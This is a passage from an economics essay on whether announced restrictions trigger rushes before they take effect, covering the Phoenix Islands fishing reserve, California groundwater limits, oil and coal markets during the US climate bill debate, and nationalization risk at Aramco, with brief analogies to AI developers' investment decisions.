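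The study's best-known global figure, a rise in the share of overfished fisheries from 65 to 72 percent, comes from a thought experiment. It assumes that every major fishing region closes 30 percent of its waters and that boats everywhere respond as they did in the Phoenix Islands. A region that already protects 5 percent of its waters would have to close another 25 percent, so fishing there would rise by 0.25 × 130 percent, or 32.5 percent, until the closures took effect. The researchers repeated this calculation for each region and for individual fisheries, and counted how many fisheries passed the sustainable limit.

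The baseline of 65 percent comes from existing estimates of the state of fisheries, and the extra 7 points depend on a single case. The calculation also ignores how well different countries manage their fisheries, which the researchers acknowledge could weaken or eliminate the effect.

### Why boats could respond so quickly

The owner of a tuna boat that had spare fishing time, or was working somewhere less valuable, could send it to the reserve within weeks without building anything. Most of the boats around Kiribati were foreign and sold their catch on world markets, so a larger catch from one reserve was unlikely to lower the price much.

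The owner also keeps everything the boat catches before the deadline, since a fishing ban can't undo earlier tuna sales. In the decision rule, g is 1 and the extra cost, c, is mostly fuel and forgone fishing elsewhere. The share s is harder to judge because tuna migrate, so a fish left in the reserve may swim out and be caught anyway, perhaps by a rival.

An AI developer can similarly redirect chips it already owns, but its gains are less secure than those from fish already sold, because a government can still order the company to switch off a finished model.

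In the University of Oregon's *Plans for marine reserves can spark overfishing, study finds*, McDermott describes the boats' behaviour as rational: "People are not stupid." But it also puzzled him and his colleagues, because standard theory predicts that boats keep entering a fishery open to all until there is no profit left, so news of a ban shouldn't make further fishing worthwhile.

They suggest that the fishery may not have reached that point yet, in which case there was still profit to compete for. Access may also have been less open than it looked, because Kiribati belongs to an agreement that limits how many days purse seiners, boats that encircle tuna with large nets, can fish. The limit gave boats with permission some protection from newcomers, but it didn't cover the large fleet of longliners, which fish with baited hooks.

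The third explanation is that experienced crews knew these waters so well that outsiders couldn't easily compete. The tracking data partly fit this, because each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to its existing fishing there, and South Korean boats dominated both before and during the surge. That pattern also fits the second explanation, and the researchers leave the question open.

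### The case for El Niño

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unraveling the blue paradox* that the surge had nothing to do with the closure. They attribute it to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the central and eastern Pacific, which they say increased fishing in several countries' waters and on the high seas. The idea is plausible because, according to the Kiribati Ministry of Environment, Lands and Agricultural Development, skipjack tuna move east to the Phoenix Islands in El Niño years.

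McDermott and colleagues rejected this explanation in a published reply, *Alternate explanations for the blue paradox do not withstand statistical scrutiny*. Their original study already gives some reason to doubt it. Allowing for sea temperature didn't change the result. The gap also opened in late 2013, while the regional surge that their critics describe ran from 2014 to 2016. A region-wide surge should also have appeared in the comparison area, where the study found no change.

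That last point is weaker than it seems, because the comparison area includes islands on both sides of the reserve. If tuna moved east, fishing could have fallen around the Gilbert Islands to the west and risen around the Line Islands to the east, leaving the area's total about the same. Sea temperature is also only a rough guide to where tuna are.

The tracking data have a further problem. *Global expansion of marine protected areas and the redistribution of fishing effort*, a later study of reserves around the world, leaves out 2012 to 2015 because satellite coverage was improving. The Phoenix Islands surge took place in those years. Better coverage wouldn't matter if it improved equally in both areas, but if the fleets in the reserve adopted trackers faster, some of the apparent surge would be boats that had been there all along.

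Anticipation of the closure still seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the surge, because the two areas matched closely beforehand. The 130 percent figure is less certain, since El Niño or better tracking could have contributed to it.

### A reserve where boats didn't rush

Boats in the Atlantic had two months' notice of a similar ban. President Obama created the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts reserve off New England on 15 September 2016, and most commercial fishing had to stop by 14 November. Lynham (2022) used the same kind of tracking data in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* to look for a rush to fish before the ban.

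He found no rush to fish in the reserve before the ban once he compared it with the waters just outside, where no ban was coming. Several tuna boats entered the reserve during the two months, and some of them fished, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. On its own, this would have suggested that the announcement caused the fishing. But boats had also become active just outside the reserve, so he concluded that fishing conditions had simply been good that autumn.

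The result doesn't refute the Phoenix Islands study, because these boats had little reason to hurry. Even when the Atlantic reserve was open, only about half a percent of the tuna fleet's fishing took place there. The squid and mackerel boats were out of season during the two months. When President Trump reopened the reserve in 2020, tuna boats didn't rush back either, which suggests they had never valued it much. Closing the boats' main fishing ground with the same notice would have been a stronger test of the study's finding.

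### How long the damage lasted

By the study's measure, the ban had made up for the extra fishing by about mid-2016. In *The blue paradox*, an article for his research centre, Meng judges that the reserve had a positive effect overall because the ban continued well beyond that point. He and his colleagues warn that a rush could do permanent harm if it pushed a fish population too low to recover or destroyed its habitat, but they don't show that either happened here.

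The extra fishing before the closure may not have harmed the tuna much. A later study found that the closure had not meaningfully increased the numbers of skipjack and bigeye, according to the Global Seafood Alliance's *Researchers find that the Phoenix Islands Protected Area did not meaningfully boost …*. Closing one part of the ocean tends to move boats to another, and tuna swim between the two. If years without fishing in the reserve added few tuna, a year and a half's worth of extra fishing there probably didn't reduce their numbers much for long.

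Kiribati decided in 2021 to replace the ban with a plan that would allow some fishing, and in 2022 it removed legal protection from most of the reserve. Satellites have detected commercial boats there since at least March 2023, according to IUCN, and only about 3 percent of the reserve remains closed, about the same share as before 2015.

Money was a large part of the reason Kiribati reopened the waters. The government had asked an expert panel to assess how much revenue the closure was costing, according to *Government of Kiribati lifts closure of Phoenix Islands Protected Area*, from the Pacific news service PINA. Owners who rushed in 2014 couldn't have known that the waters would reopen. If they had expected it, they would have had less reason to hurry.

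### What the researchers advise about notice

McDermott and colleagues recommend that governments spend less time designing reserves, so that boats have less time to increase their fishing beforehand. Meng considers speed most important where a fish population is close to the point where it can't recover. But McDermott also told the conservation group Oceana, in *Fishing pressure can surge before marine reserves are created, new study finds* (2018), that creating reserves faster is too simple an answer, because reserves need local people's support, which takes time to build.

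Giving less official notice of the ban might not have helped much in the Phoenix Islands. If the study's dates are right, boats increased their fishing several months before Tong's speech. Even if Kiribati had imposed the ban on the day he announced it, much of the extra fishing would already have taken place.

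## Groundwater pumping before California's limits

California's farmers had a much longer warning than the tuna boats. In September 2014 legislators passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, which requires over-pumped areas to stop depleting their groundwater by 2040 or 2042. In the years researchers have studied, farmers don't appear to have pumped more before the limits arrived or to have started cutting back early. The act also contains a state-control trigger, which lets a state board take over groundwater management if local agencies fail to produce an adequate plan. That threat has changed the agencies' behaviour within a year or two.

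### The deadline and the takeover clause

Before the act, most Californian landowners could pump as much water as they liked from under their land. Legislators left limiting them to new local agencies, which formed by 2017. Agencies in the most depleted areas had to adopt plans by 31 January 2020 and the rest by 31 January 2022. Each agency could choose its own methods, as long as its plan would prevent serious harm such as falling water levels or sinking land. Agencies would have to impose larger cuts where farmers pumped far more water than nature replaced.

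The state's Department of Water Resources reviews the plans. If it finds one inadequate, it refers the area to the State Water Resources Control Board, which can put the area on probation. Most farmers there must then report their pumping and pay $300 per well and $20 per acre-foot (about 1,230 cubic metres), according to the State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026). The local agencies keep their powers during probation.

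The State Water Board's *What is State Intervention?* explains that local agencies also get at least a year to correct their plan. If they fail, the board can adopt an "interim plan", which may restrict pumping under the California Water Code's *Section 10735.8* (2019). The state then decides how much people may pump until the local agencies can do so adequately, but it doesn't acquire anyone's wells.

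### Comparing farms on either side of a boundary

In *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons*, Bruno and Hagerty (2025) looked for changes in farmers' behaviour before California's pumping limits took effect. They couldn't simply compare heavily depleted areas with others, because most of the depleted ones are in the southern Central Valley, where the climate differs and farmers were already planting orchards faster.

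They instead compared farms near the boundaries between subbasins, the act's administrative areas. Groundwater flows freely under these boundaries, so farmers on both sides pump from about the same depth, but the cuts they expect can differ a lot. In *How is SGMA affecting growers’ planting and drilling decisions?*, Bruno and Hagerty give the example of a grower who faces a cut of 1 acre-foot per acre while a neighbour across the boundary faces a quarter of that.

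The study covers 73 pairs of neighbouring subbasins and only the land within 15 kilometres of each boundary. It stacks all the pairs into one dataset and applies the same difference-in-differences method as the fishing study. Simplified, the equation is

outcome = γM + δ(M × Middle) + β(M × After) + local conditions that year + error,

where M is 1 on the side of the boundary that faces larger cuts and 0 on the other. "After" is 1 from 2020, when farmers could read the plans. "Middle" covers the years between the act and the plans, when farmers knew limits were coming but not how large they would be. The estimate of interest is β, the change in the gap between neighbours since before the act. The local conditions are separate for each year and each 5-kilometre stretch of boundary, so the equation compares fields that lie roughly opposite each other. It also adjusts for deliveries of river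 water.

Bruno and Hagerty couldn't observe the cuts farmers expected, so they averaged three estimates, two from the local plans and one from a state hydrological model. The estimated cuts differed between neighbours by an average of 0.12 acre-feet per acre, which is modest, since Californian fruit, vegetables and nuts need between 1.5 and 4.

Bruno and Hagerty used satellite images to see where farmers had planted orchards and vineyards, and drilling reports to identify new wells. Few farmers metered their pumping, so the researchers built an index of water use from the crop in each field and the amount that crop usually needs. The index would not rise if a farmer gave the same trees more water.

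### No detectable rush or cutback

| Yearly outcome | Effect of facing larger cuts | 95% confidence interval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land newly planted with orchards or vineyards | +0.3 percentage points | −0.1 to +0.7 | 1.1% |
| New wells per square mile | 0.000 | −0.006 to +0.006 | 0.043 |
| Water use, acre-feet per acre | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.07 | 2.9 |

These intervals are calculated from the study's rounded standard errors. The study's text gives a narrower range for water use, −0.02 to +0.06, which matches a 90 percent interval.

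All three intervals include zero, but the study could still have missed a modest rush. It rules out a change of more than about 14 percent in either direction for wells, but it can't rule out 60 percent faster planting for orchards. The water interval is narrow relative to total use of 2.9 acre-feet, but its upper end is more than half of the 0.12 acre-foot gap in expected cuts.

Other checks make an undetected rush less likely. Farms outside the districts that deliver river water had the most at stake because they depend entirely on groundwater, yet they showed no detectable response either. When Bruno and Hagerty varied the width of the strip around each boundary from 5 to 50 kilometres, the estimates for orchards were positive in wide strips and negative in narrow ones.

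The method can't detect a rush of equal size on both sides of a boundary. Land under orchards and vineyards grew by almost 50 percent after the act passed, but it had been growing since 2010, and the trend did not visibly change after 2014. Almonds were also very profitable, so farmers had reason to plant them regardless of the law.

### Why a free-for-all leaves little to bring forward

In Bruno and Hagerty's model, N identical farmers share an aquifer, the underground layer that holds the water. Pumping lowers the water level, which makes later pumping more expensive for all of them. Each farmer keeps pumping until

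value of the last acre-foot = cost of pumping it + (1/N) × later cost to all users.

Suppose an acre-foot costs $100 to pump and adds $60 to everyone's later costs. A farmer who has the aquifer alone bears the whole $60, so they stop when another acre-foot is worth less than $160 to them. The rest stays in the ground for later. If 60 farmers share the aquifer, each bears only $1 of the later cost and keeps pumping until the water is worth $101. (These numbers are invented.)

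Suppose the government now announces a limit on future pumping. Saved water makes later pumping cheaper, but that matters less to someone who will be allowed to pump less, so say the later cost falls from $60 to $30. The sole owner now pumps until the water is worth $130, using up some of what they had been saving. Each of the 60 farmers pumps only slightly more, stopping when the water is worth $100.50 instead of $101.

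The model gives the extra pumping today, for each unit by which the future limit tightens, as

k / [(1 + r)bN].

Here k is how much pumping costs rise as the water level falls, b is how quickly additional water loses its value to a farmer, and r is the interest rate over the whole wait. As N grows, the extra pumping approaches zero. Economists call such early extraction a "green paradox", and it happens only if someone was holding back. If no one is, everyone already takes all the water worth pumping, so they have no pumping to bring forward when limits are announced. The same may be true of AI developers who are already racing.

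Real aquifers fall between open access and sole ownership. Only landowners can easily reach the water, and it moves slowly, so a farmer who pumps hard lowers their own water level more than a distant neighbour's. Some farmers may also pump less out of consideration for others. California's farmers could therefore have been saving some water that they could pump before the limits took effect, though less than a sole owner would have saved.

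### How a coming limit discourages orchards

Farmers can't use much more water on the same crops, so to pump substantially more, they usually have to plant crops that need more water or drill a well. An orchard costs a lot to plant, earns nothing for several years and then produces for decades. It is worth less if the farmer expects to run short of water during those decades, so a coming limit can reduce planting and pumping before it takes effect.

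The model also includes an opposing effect. An orchard makes its owner pump more now, which raises their own pumping costs later. A limit makes those later costs matter less, because the owner will be pumping less by then. This effect is strong when few farmers share the aquifer and disappears when many do. If everything else stays fixed, the model predicts the following responses to a stricter limit.

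| Farmers sharing the aquifer | Planting before the limit | Pumping before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Rises | Rises |
| An intermediate number | Falls | Rises |
| Many | Falls | Falls |

Bruno and Hagerty reject the explanation that the two effects cancelled out in California, because they measured both planting and pumping and neither changed. In the model, planting stays the same only on the border between the first two rows, where bN equals k, and pumping stays the same only on the border between the last two, where bN is larger. No aquifer can be on both borders at once, so cancellation can't explain both results.

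That argument works for identical farmers sharing a single aquifer. The estimates average over 73 pairs, so more planting in some could have offset less planting in others. Bruno and Hagerty found no consistent differences of this kind, although the wide interval for orchards does not rule them out.

A free-for-all can't explain the whole result either. It would explain why farmers didn't rush, but according to the last row of the table, they should then have planted and pumped less, so something must have weakened that response too.

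### Disbelief or a distant date

Bruno and Hagerty doubt the explanation that farmers didn't expect the state to enforce the limits. Rural appraisers reported that the act was already affecting land prices, and many farmers sat on the boards of the local agencies that would impose the cuts.

They think it more likely that the date was too far away. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar lost in twenty years counts as about 38 cents today, and at 10 percent, about 15 cents. In the model, heavy discounting weakens the incentives both to rush and to cut back, which would fit the findings.

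The land prices don't fit this explanation well, however, since buyers who pay less for land because of limits in 2040 are thinking that far ahead. Perhaps they are more patient than farmers with loans to repay, or expected some cuts much sooner. Even a patient farmer might have planted an orchard in 2020, because it could earn good money before the deadline. The study didn't measure farmers' beliefs or how heavily they discount the future, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Its data also end in 2021 for crops and 2022 for wells, before the state had put any area on probation, when doubts about enforcement were more reasonable than they are now.

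Farmers may have had another reason not to rush. Bruno and Hagerty assume that agencies will divide the cuts evenly by acre, as Californian water districts usually do with river water. Under that rule, a farmer who pumps heavily today wouldn't get a larger allowance later. In the decision rule, g equals s. If agencies based allowances on past use instead, farmers would have a reason to pump more before that use was measured.

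### What local agencies did when the state threatened to take over

Agencies in more than 90 basins submitted plans by 2022, and the department has since referred seven areas to the board, according to the State Water Board's *Kern County Subbasin avoids probation under SGMA and returns to DWR oversight*. The board put the first, Tulare Lake, on probation in April 2024 and the nearby Tule subbasin later that year. Four others had avoided probation by April 2026 after their agencies improved their plans. The seventh, Pleasant Valley, was still under consideration in May, according to slides from the State Water Board (2026).

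Delta-Mendota was one of the four, referred by the department in 2023 because its 23 agencies had plans that didn't fit together. The following year the agencies adopted a single plan, with help for households whose drinking wells were at risk, according to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*. SJV Water's *Fourth San Joaquin Valley groundwater region avoids state intervention* quotes a board member as saying the standard was "progress, not perfection". The agencies had to improve their plan to escape probation, but they still had most of the work of balancing the aquifer to do.

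Elsewhere the threat led to resistance. The Kings County Farm Bureau sued over Tulare Lake's probation and won an order suspending it in September 2024. An appeal court reversed the order thirteen months later, but in August 2026 the trial court again blocked enforcement, this time only in two agencies' territories.

In the Tule subbasin, some water districts left an agency that the board had criticized. A new agency is now responsible for the farmland they left behind, which relies almost entirely on groundwater, according to SJV Water's *'Brutal' groundwater plan may be only path forward for Tulare County growers*. Leaving could help the districts, because the board can exempt a well-run agency from parts of probation. But when eight Tule agencies asked for "good actor" exemptions from fees and reporting, the board refused, the California Farm Bureau's *State Water Board Denies Tule Subbasin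 Relief Request* (2026) reports. Growers told the board at that hearing that they were already leaving fields empty and pumping less, though they had an interest in saying so because they were asking for relief.

The board had not yet imposed a pumping plan anywhere by July 2026, when its staff outlined one for Tule. Over-pumping there has sunk the land by up to 7.7 feet since 2015, and repairing the Friant-Kern Canal, a major irrigation canal, would cost an estimated $797 million. Growers within two miles of the canal could be banned from pumping as early as April 2027, according to SJV Water's *State poised to nix pumping along Friant-Kern Canal in Tulare County*. Eleven of the twelve local agencies were writing a joint plan, and they can keep control if the board accepts it in time.

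Many of these farmers have little to gain from rushing to pump, because much of the land near the canal grows citrus and pistachios. The trees need water every year, and watering them twice as much in 2026 won't get them through a dry 2027. Otherwise this would be a better test of whether farmers rush, since nine months is too short a wait for discounting to matter much.

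## Oil production ahead of climate law and of nationalization

California's farmers mostly share their groundwater, so they had little pumping to bring forward. The owner of an oil field has a private stock and can save some of it to sell later. A coming restriction can therefore make the owner sell sooner. Oil and coal markets seem to have shifted slightly toward earlier sales while the US Congress debated a climate bill that never passed. The threat of a state takeover has a more mixed effect, because it encourages owners to empty their existing wells but discourages them from drilling new ones.

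### Why an owner leaves oil in the ground

Most Saudi fields can produce a barrel for less than $10, while oil trades at $60 to $80, according to *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024). Owners still don't pump as fast as they can, for a reason the economist Harold Hotelling explained in 1931. A barrel sold today can't be sold later, so the owner compares today's price, plus the interest it would earn, with the price they expect in the future.

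Suppose oil costs nothing to pump and sells for $70, and the interest rate is 3 percent. Waiting a year pays only if the price will reach at least $72.10. If owners expect less than that, they sell more now, and today's price falls until waiting is as good as selling. If they expect more, they hold oil back and today's price rises. The price therefore rises at the interest rate, and people gradually buy less.

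Let S₀ be the stock of oil at the start and δ the interest rate. The elasticity η measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. When η is 0.59, a 1 percent rise in price cuts consumption by about 0.59 percent. Since the price rises at the rate δ, consumption falls at the rate δη. Total sales over all time must equal S₀, because an owner gains nothing from oil that nobody ever buys. Only one path meets both conditions:

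q(t) = δηS₀e^(−δηt)

Norman and Schlenker use δ = 0.03 and η = 0.59, so δη is 0.0177. At that rate, owners sell about 1.8 percent of the stock in the first year and half of it within 39 years.

### How a distant limit raises sales today

If a law caps oil consumption from some future date, owners can no longer sell all the oil they were saving for the capped years. They sell some of it before the cap begins and the rest long afterward, once consumption would have fallen below the cap anyway. The extra early supply lowers today's price, so people burn more oil now. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this effect the "green paradox" in 2008, and it is the same effect as in the groundwater model. In the simplest version, the cap changes when people burn the oil but not how much they burn in total.

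Norman and Schlenker illustrate this with an 83 percent cut by 2050, the target in the American bill. Without a cap, consumption in their example would fall to about half its starting level by 2050 and wouldn't reach the capped level until 2110. With the cap, owners sell faster from the beginning. Under the same assumptions, consumption at the start would be about a fifth higher and the price more than a quarter lower.

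The example treats the cap as worldwide, holds demand constant and assumes owners can start or stop pumping instantly, so it isn't a forecast. In practice, closing a working well is costly and drilling a new one takes time.

The need for new wells could also weaken the paradox. Norman and Schlenker describe a model by Kellogg (2024) in which demand for oil falls to zero over 75 years. Producers then stop drilling because new wells no longer pay for themselves, and some oil stays in the ground for good. But if 15 percent of demand remains, for example for aircraft fuel and plastics, producers extract nearly all of it.

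### Matching betting odds to oil prices

The Waxman–Markey bill would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions by issuing a shrinking number of tradable permits. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but the effort failed in the Senate the following year. On Intrade, an online prediction market, people traded a contract that paid a dollar if the United States established such a permit system by the end of 2010, so a price of 40 cents implied a 40 percent chance. The price peaked at 57 cents when the House passed the bill.

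Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in these odds with changes in oil futures, which are contracts that set a price now for oil delivered later. They used 24 contracts, for delivery between one month and two years ahead, from May 2009 to December 2010. Simplified, their equation is

change in futures price = β × change in odds + γ × change in share prices + monthly effects + error.

The share-price term controls for economic news that moves all markets at once. The estimate of β is −3.44, so going from no chance of the law to certainty would lower oil futures prices by 3.44 percent. A ten-percentage-point rise in that chance would lower the price of an $80 barrel by about 28 cents.

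Norman and Schlenker multiplied the price change by an elasticity of 0.6, taken from earlier research, to estimate the change in consumption. Their main estimate is that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by about 2 percent before its limits took effect. An earlier version of their paper estimated 2 to 4 percent. Both estimates are far below the one-fifth rise in the illustration, as one would expect from a law that directly bound only one country.

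The 2 percent figure is probably too high for the first year. The elasticity of 0.6 describes buyers' long-run response, after they have had time to replace cars and boilers. Norman and Schlenker use 0.26 for short-run responses, which would give a rise of about 0.9 percent. Consumption might rise by 2 percent if the price stayed low for years.

The paper estimates that the debate alone also raised oil consumption, because the oil price was lower while the odds of passage were above zero. It puts the extra oil burned over those twenty months at 8 million tonnes in one place and roughly 10 million in another. Either amount is about one day of world consumption, or less than 0.2 percent of the total for the period.

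The bill never became law, and bettors never gave it more than a 57 percent chance, but it still seems to have changed what people did. This is partly because a trader who already has oil in a tank can sell it a few months early at almost no extra cost. In the decision rule, the extra cost c is then close to zero, so even a small chance of the law is enough to justify selling early. A company that has to build a data centre to benefit from acting early needs the law to be much more likely.

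### Whether cheap oil could have helped the bill

The same pattern would appear if oil prices affected the bill's chances, rather than the reverse. Voters may mind a climate law less when fuel is cheap, so a fall in oil prices could have made the bill more likely to pass. Norman and Schlenker give several reasons to doubt this.

The largest moves in the odds mostly followed political events, such as senators joining or abandoning the bill after meetings scheduled well in advance. Day-to-day changes in the oil price can't have set those dates. On the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five points, the estimated effect on oil was about twice as large, at −7.08. Each day's oil price also showed no link to the next day's change in the odds, though one might have appeared if falling oil prices had been improving the bill's prospects.

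A climate law might also lower oil prices because traders expect it to slow the economy. In that case copper should have fallen too, since its price follows the stock market as closely as oil's does. Neither copper nor aluminium responded significantly to the law's odds of passing.

Early compliance, the opposite of a rush, could also lower the oil price. If drivers expected expensive fuel and bought smaller cars straight away, they would use less oil, and oil would pile up in storage. Norman and Schlenker found that American oil stocks instead tended to shrink when the bill's chances rose, which suggests that owners were selling sooner. However, the data on stocks are only weekly, and the relationship changes sign when the comparison is limited to the largest moves.

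Contracts for later delivery moved at least as much as those for the next month. Most oil news affects later contracts less. During the same twenty months, about 90 percent of an ordinary change in the current price carried over to the one-month contract, but only 58 percent carried over to the two-year contract. A law that permanently changes how much oil people can use should affect prices years ahead. Part of the response may also have taken time, because new wells can't produce immediately.

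The betting data are the weak point. Few people traded the contract, and on days with any trading the median volume was 12. Small movements in the odds may therefore mean little, although the estimates remained similar on busier days. The dating of the odds is a bigger problem. Norman and Schlenker received the Intrade data from two researchers whose dates differed by a day, and they used one researcher's dates. Their result appears when they match oil prices with the same day's odds and disappears when they use the next day's, so it depends on that choice being correct.

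They also looked at two court cases. In June 2015 a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by 2020. Oil futures fell that day by 0.55 to 0.9 percent more than share prices would predict. Oil futures also fell by about half a percent in December 2006, when news reports suggested that the US Supreme Court's swing judge would side with states seeking regulation of carbon dioxide from cars. Both falls fit the theory, but they add little evidence for it because oil prices often move that much in a day for unrelated reasons.

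### Coal prices when the bill collapsed

*Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) examines how coal futures responded when a climate law became less likely. The Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010, when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support, and coal prices rose more than general market movements would explain. Lemoine's 2013 working paper put the rise at $1.30 per short ton (about 907 kilograms).

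The price rise appears to come from storage. While limits seemed likely, storing coal was less attractive, so more of it was available to burn. When the limits became unlikely, people wanted to store more and the price went up. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, around 0.2 percent of annual US emissions, although the bill was meant to cut emissions only after 2013.

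Norman and Schlenker think his general conclusion is right but doubt that a single event can establish it. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico that same week and could have affected energy prices on its own. It is also unclear when traders learned that the bill was in trouble. Its odds on Intrade fell by five points on Saturday 24 April and another five on Sunday, then rose by almost five on Monday, when the coal price rose. The two markets didn't move together that day, though futures traders may have been catching up with the weekend's news.

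Norman and Schlenker also applied their method to coal and found only a small, statistically insignificant response over the whole period. They suggest that air-quality rules already restricted US coal so much that a climate law would have changed little. The evidence for early use is therefore weaker for coal than for oil.

Neither study shows that the bill would have done more harm than good. Lemoine's working paper concludes from the behaviour of natural gas prices that the bill would eventually have lowered total emissions if it had passed. As with the Phoenix Islands, a permanent limit can make up for a burst of activity beforehand. This case is unusual because the limit never came, so nothing offset the extra burning.

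### When the state may take the field

A climate law limits how much oil everyone can sell, while nationalization transfers the oil to the state. In 1975, the economist Ngo Van Long worked out how an owner should extract a resource that the government might take at an unknown date. He concluded that the threat makes the owner extract too fast, because the owner loses whatever is still in the ground on the day of the takeover.

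Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, express the gamble with the formula

value now = profit this year + [(1 − π)/(1 + r)] × expected value next year,

where r is the interest rate and π is the chance of losing everything before next year. Takeover risk works like a higher interest rate. If every owner faced a risk of 10 percent a year, the δ in Hotelling's formula would rise from 0.03 to roughly 0.13, and first-year sales would go from 1.8 percent of the stock to about 7.7 percent.

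*Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation* (Konrad and colleagues, 1994) shows that Long's result depends on the owner having a safer place to put the money, such as a Swiss bank account. If the government can seize the money as easily as the oil, the owner gains nothing from rapid extraction. Likewise, an AI company would not protect its money from the Sanders stock tax by keeping it as cash.

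Long's result can also weaken when several companies draw on the same oil field. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* models a government that may exclude some of the companies, and no company knows in advance which ones. A company that might be allowed to stay has some reason to leave oil in the ground, since it could later share the field with fewer rivals.

### Why riskier countries often pump less

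The owner in Long's model only has to decide when to pump. Real owners first have to pay for exploration, wells, pumps and pipelines, and they would lose that investment too in a takeover. The table gives two hypothetical decisions, both at an interest rate of 3 percent.

| Decision | No takeover risk | 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pump a barrel now for $60 profit, or wait for $66 next year | Waiting is worth $64.08, so wait | Waiting is worth $57.67, so pump now |
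| Spend $100m on a well that earns $112m next year | The well is worth $108.7m, so drill | The well is worth $97.9m, so don't drill |

The risk of nationalization speeds up production from an existing well but discourages the owner from drilling a new one. In Bohn and Deacon's model, a rise in risk increases production at first, but output later falls because owners invest less in equipment. Which effect is larger depends on how much capital is needed to extract the oil.

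To measure how secure owners were, Bohn and Deacon first estimated how investment of all kinds varied with politics, after allowing for economic differences. They used 3,225 observations from around the world, each covering one country in one year. Parliamentary democracies, for example, invested a share of national output 8.5 percentage points higher than monarchies did, and countries with frequent revolutions invested less. Bohn and Deacon combined these political effects into an index of ownership security and compared it with oil data.

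Owners in more secure countries drilled more and pumped faster. A difference of one standard deviation in the index, a typical gap between countries, was associated with 46 percent more drilling and 25 percent more production relative to known reserves. By contrast, riskier countries lost more of their forest, and people can cut trees with little equipment. This contrast supports the explanation that insecure ownership slows oil production because producing oil requires investment.

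The oil result comes mainly from comparing different countries, which may differ in ways the study doesn't capture. Secure countries, for example, may also have better engineers or easier access to loans. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for permanent differences between countries, security was no longer significantly linked to production or drilling. The index may change too little within most countries to reveal an effect. Either way, the study can't show clearly what happens when a given country becomes riskier.

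Bohn and Deacon examined 25 countries separately and found a significant relationship between ownership risk and oil production in seven. In four countries, production was slower when risk was higher, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman it was faster. Ownership security in those three was low on average and changed a lot, and they suggest this may have made the short-run incentive to pump dominant.

Production also tended to be faster in countries with frequent political assassinations or guerrilla warfare, even though it was slower under most undemocratic governments. Bohn and Deacon interpret the type of government as a sign of how safe the equipment is, and violent events as a sign that owners could lose the oil itself. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

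A climate limit that starts years from now needn't discourage drilling as the risk of nationalization can. A well drilled soon enough can earn back its cost before the limit applies, whereas a takeover at an unknown date could come the month after drilling. Norman and Schlenker cite a study by Merrill (2018), which found that oil and gas companies moved up investment in wells after climate bills cleared committee in Congress.

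AI developers decide both how heavily to use what they have built and whether to build more. The owner of an existing data centre, like the owner of a finished well, has already paid most of its costs, and so would want to use it heavily while they still can. A planned data centre is more like an undrilled field, and fear of a takeover makes it less attractive. But unused computing time, unlike oil left in the ground, cannot be sold later. A finished model that a developer is holding back for further testing is more like stored oil, because the developer can still release it later.

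### Whether Aramco's owners overproduced Saudi oil

In the 1970s, critics accused the American owners of Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, of pumping Saudi Arabia's fields too fast because they expected to lose them. Pumping too fast can lower a field's pressure and leave behind oil that slower production would have recovered. Owners who expect to lose a field have less reason to care about that oil. The accusation fits Long's theory well, but the evidence for it is weak.

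Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California owned Aramco, and they had a motive to pump faster because King Faisal threatened in 1973 to nationalize it. Time's *OIL*, an article on the company's uncertain future, reports that output rose from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1970 to a peak of 8.2 million just before the war of October 1973. The company was aiming for 11 million.

Demand could explain the same increase. Saudi Aramco's official history, *Energy to the World*, says that world demand began rising sharply in the early 1970s and prompted Aramco to expand its processing capacity. The company has an interest in that account, but total production figures alone can't show whether the owners were responding to demand or rushing to beat nationalization. Evidence of a rush would have to come from engineering records showing that the owners exceeded safe rates in particular fields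 because of the threat.

The US Senate investigated the companies, but much of the attention went to their politics. According to JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974), testimony released by a subcommittee in August 1974 showed that the four owners had run a six-month campaign to weaken American support for Israel. They did so on Faisal's orders, after he threatened to nationalize. This shows that they took the threat seriously and tried to keep the king on their side, and damaging his oil fields would hardly have helped them do that.

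Questions about the fields continued with a 1979 Senate staff report, *The future of Saudi Arabian oil production*. According to Petroleum News, the energy banker Matthew Simmons decades later used transcripts of 1970s Senate hearings for *Twilight in the Desert*, his book about the problems of Saudi fields. But technical trouble in an old field does not prove that its owners deliberately rushed production, because fields lose pressure under careful owners too.

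The best independent check from the period found no sign of severe damage to Saudi Arabia's oil fields. *Critical Factors Affecting Saudi Arabia's Oil Decisions* (Staats, 1978) is a report to Congress by its audit office, whose investigators had inspected major installations the previous autumn. They found no insurmountable technical obstacle to raising capacity from 10.5 million to 13.5 million barrels a day by the early 1980s. They expected many technical problems, but of a kind "normal to maturing and depleting reservoirs". Production averaged over 9 million barrels a day in 1977, more than at the 1973 peak of the supposed rush. The investigators relied partly on officials who wanted to present the fields well, so milder overproduction remains possible.

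The terms of the takeover also gave the owners less reason to rush than Long's theory assumes. When the Saudi government raised its share to 60 percent in 1974, the four companies expected a contract to buy most of the government's oil, according to the Los Angeles Times. Late that year they agreed to sell the remaining 40 percent. Time's *Gushing profits, big tax breaks and divided loyalties*, written when output had reached about 9.5 million barrels a day, still described the companies as joint owners. They were losing the oil in the ground, but they could hope to keep selling much of it for years if they stayed on good terms with the government.

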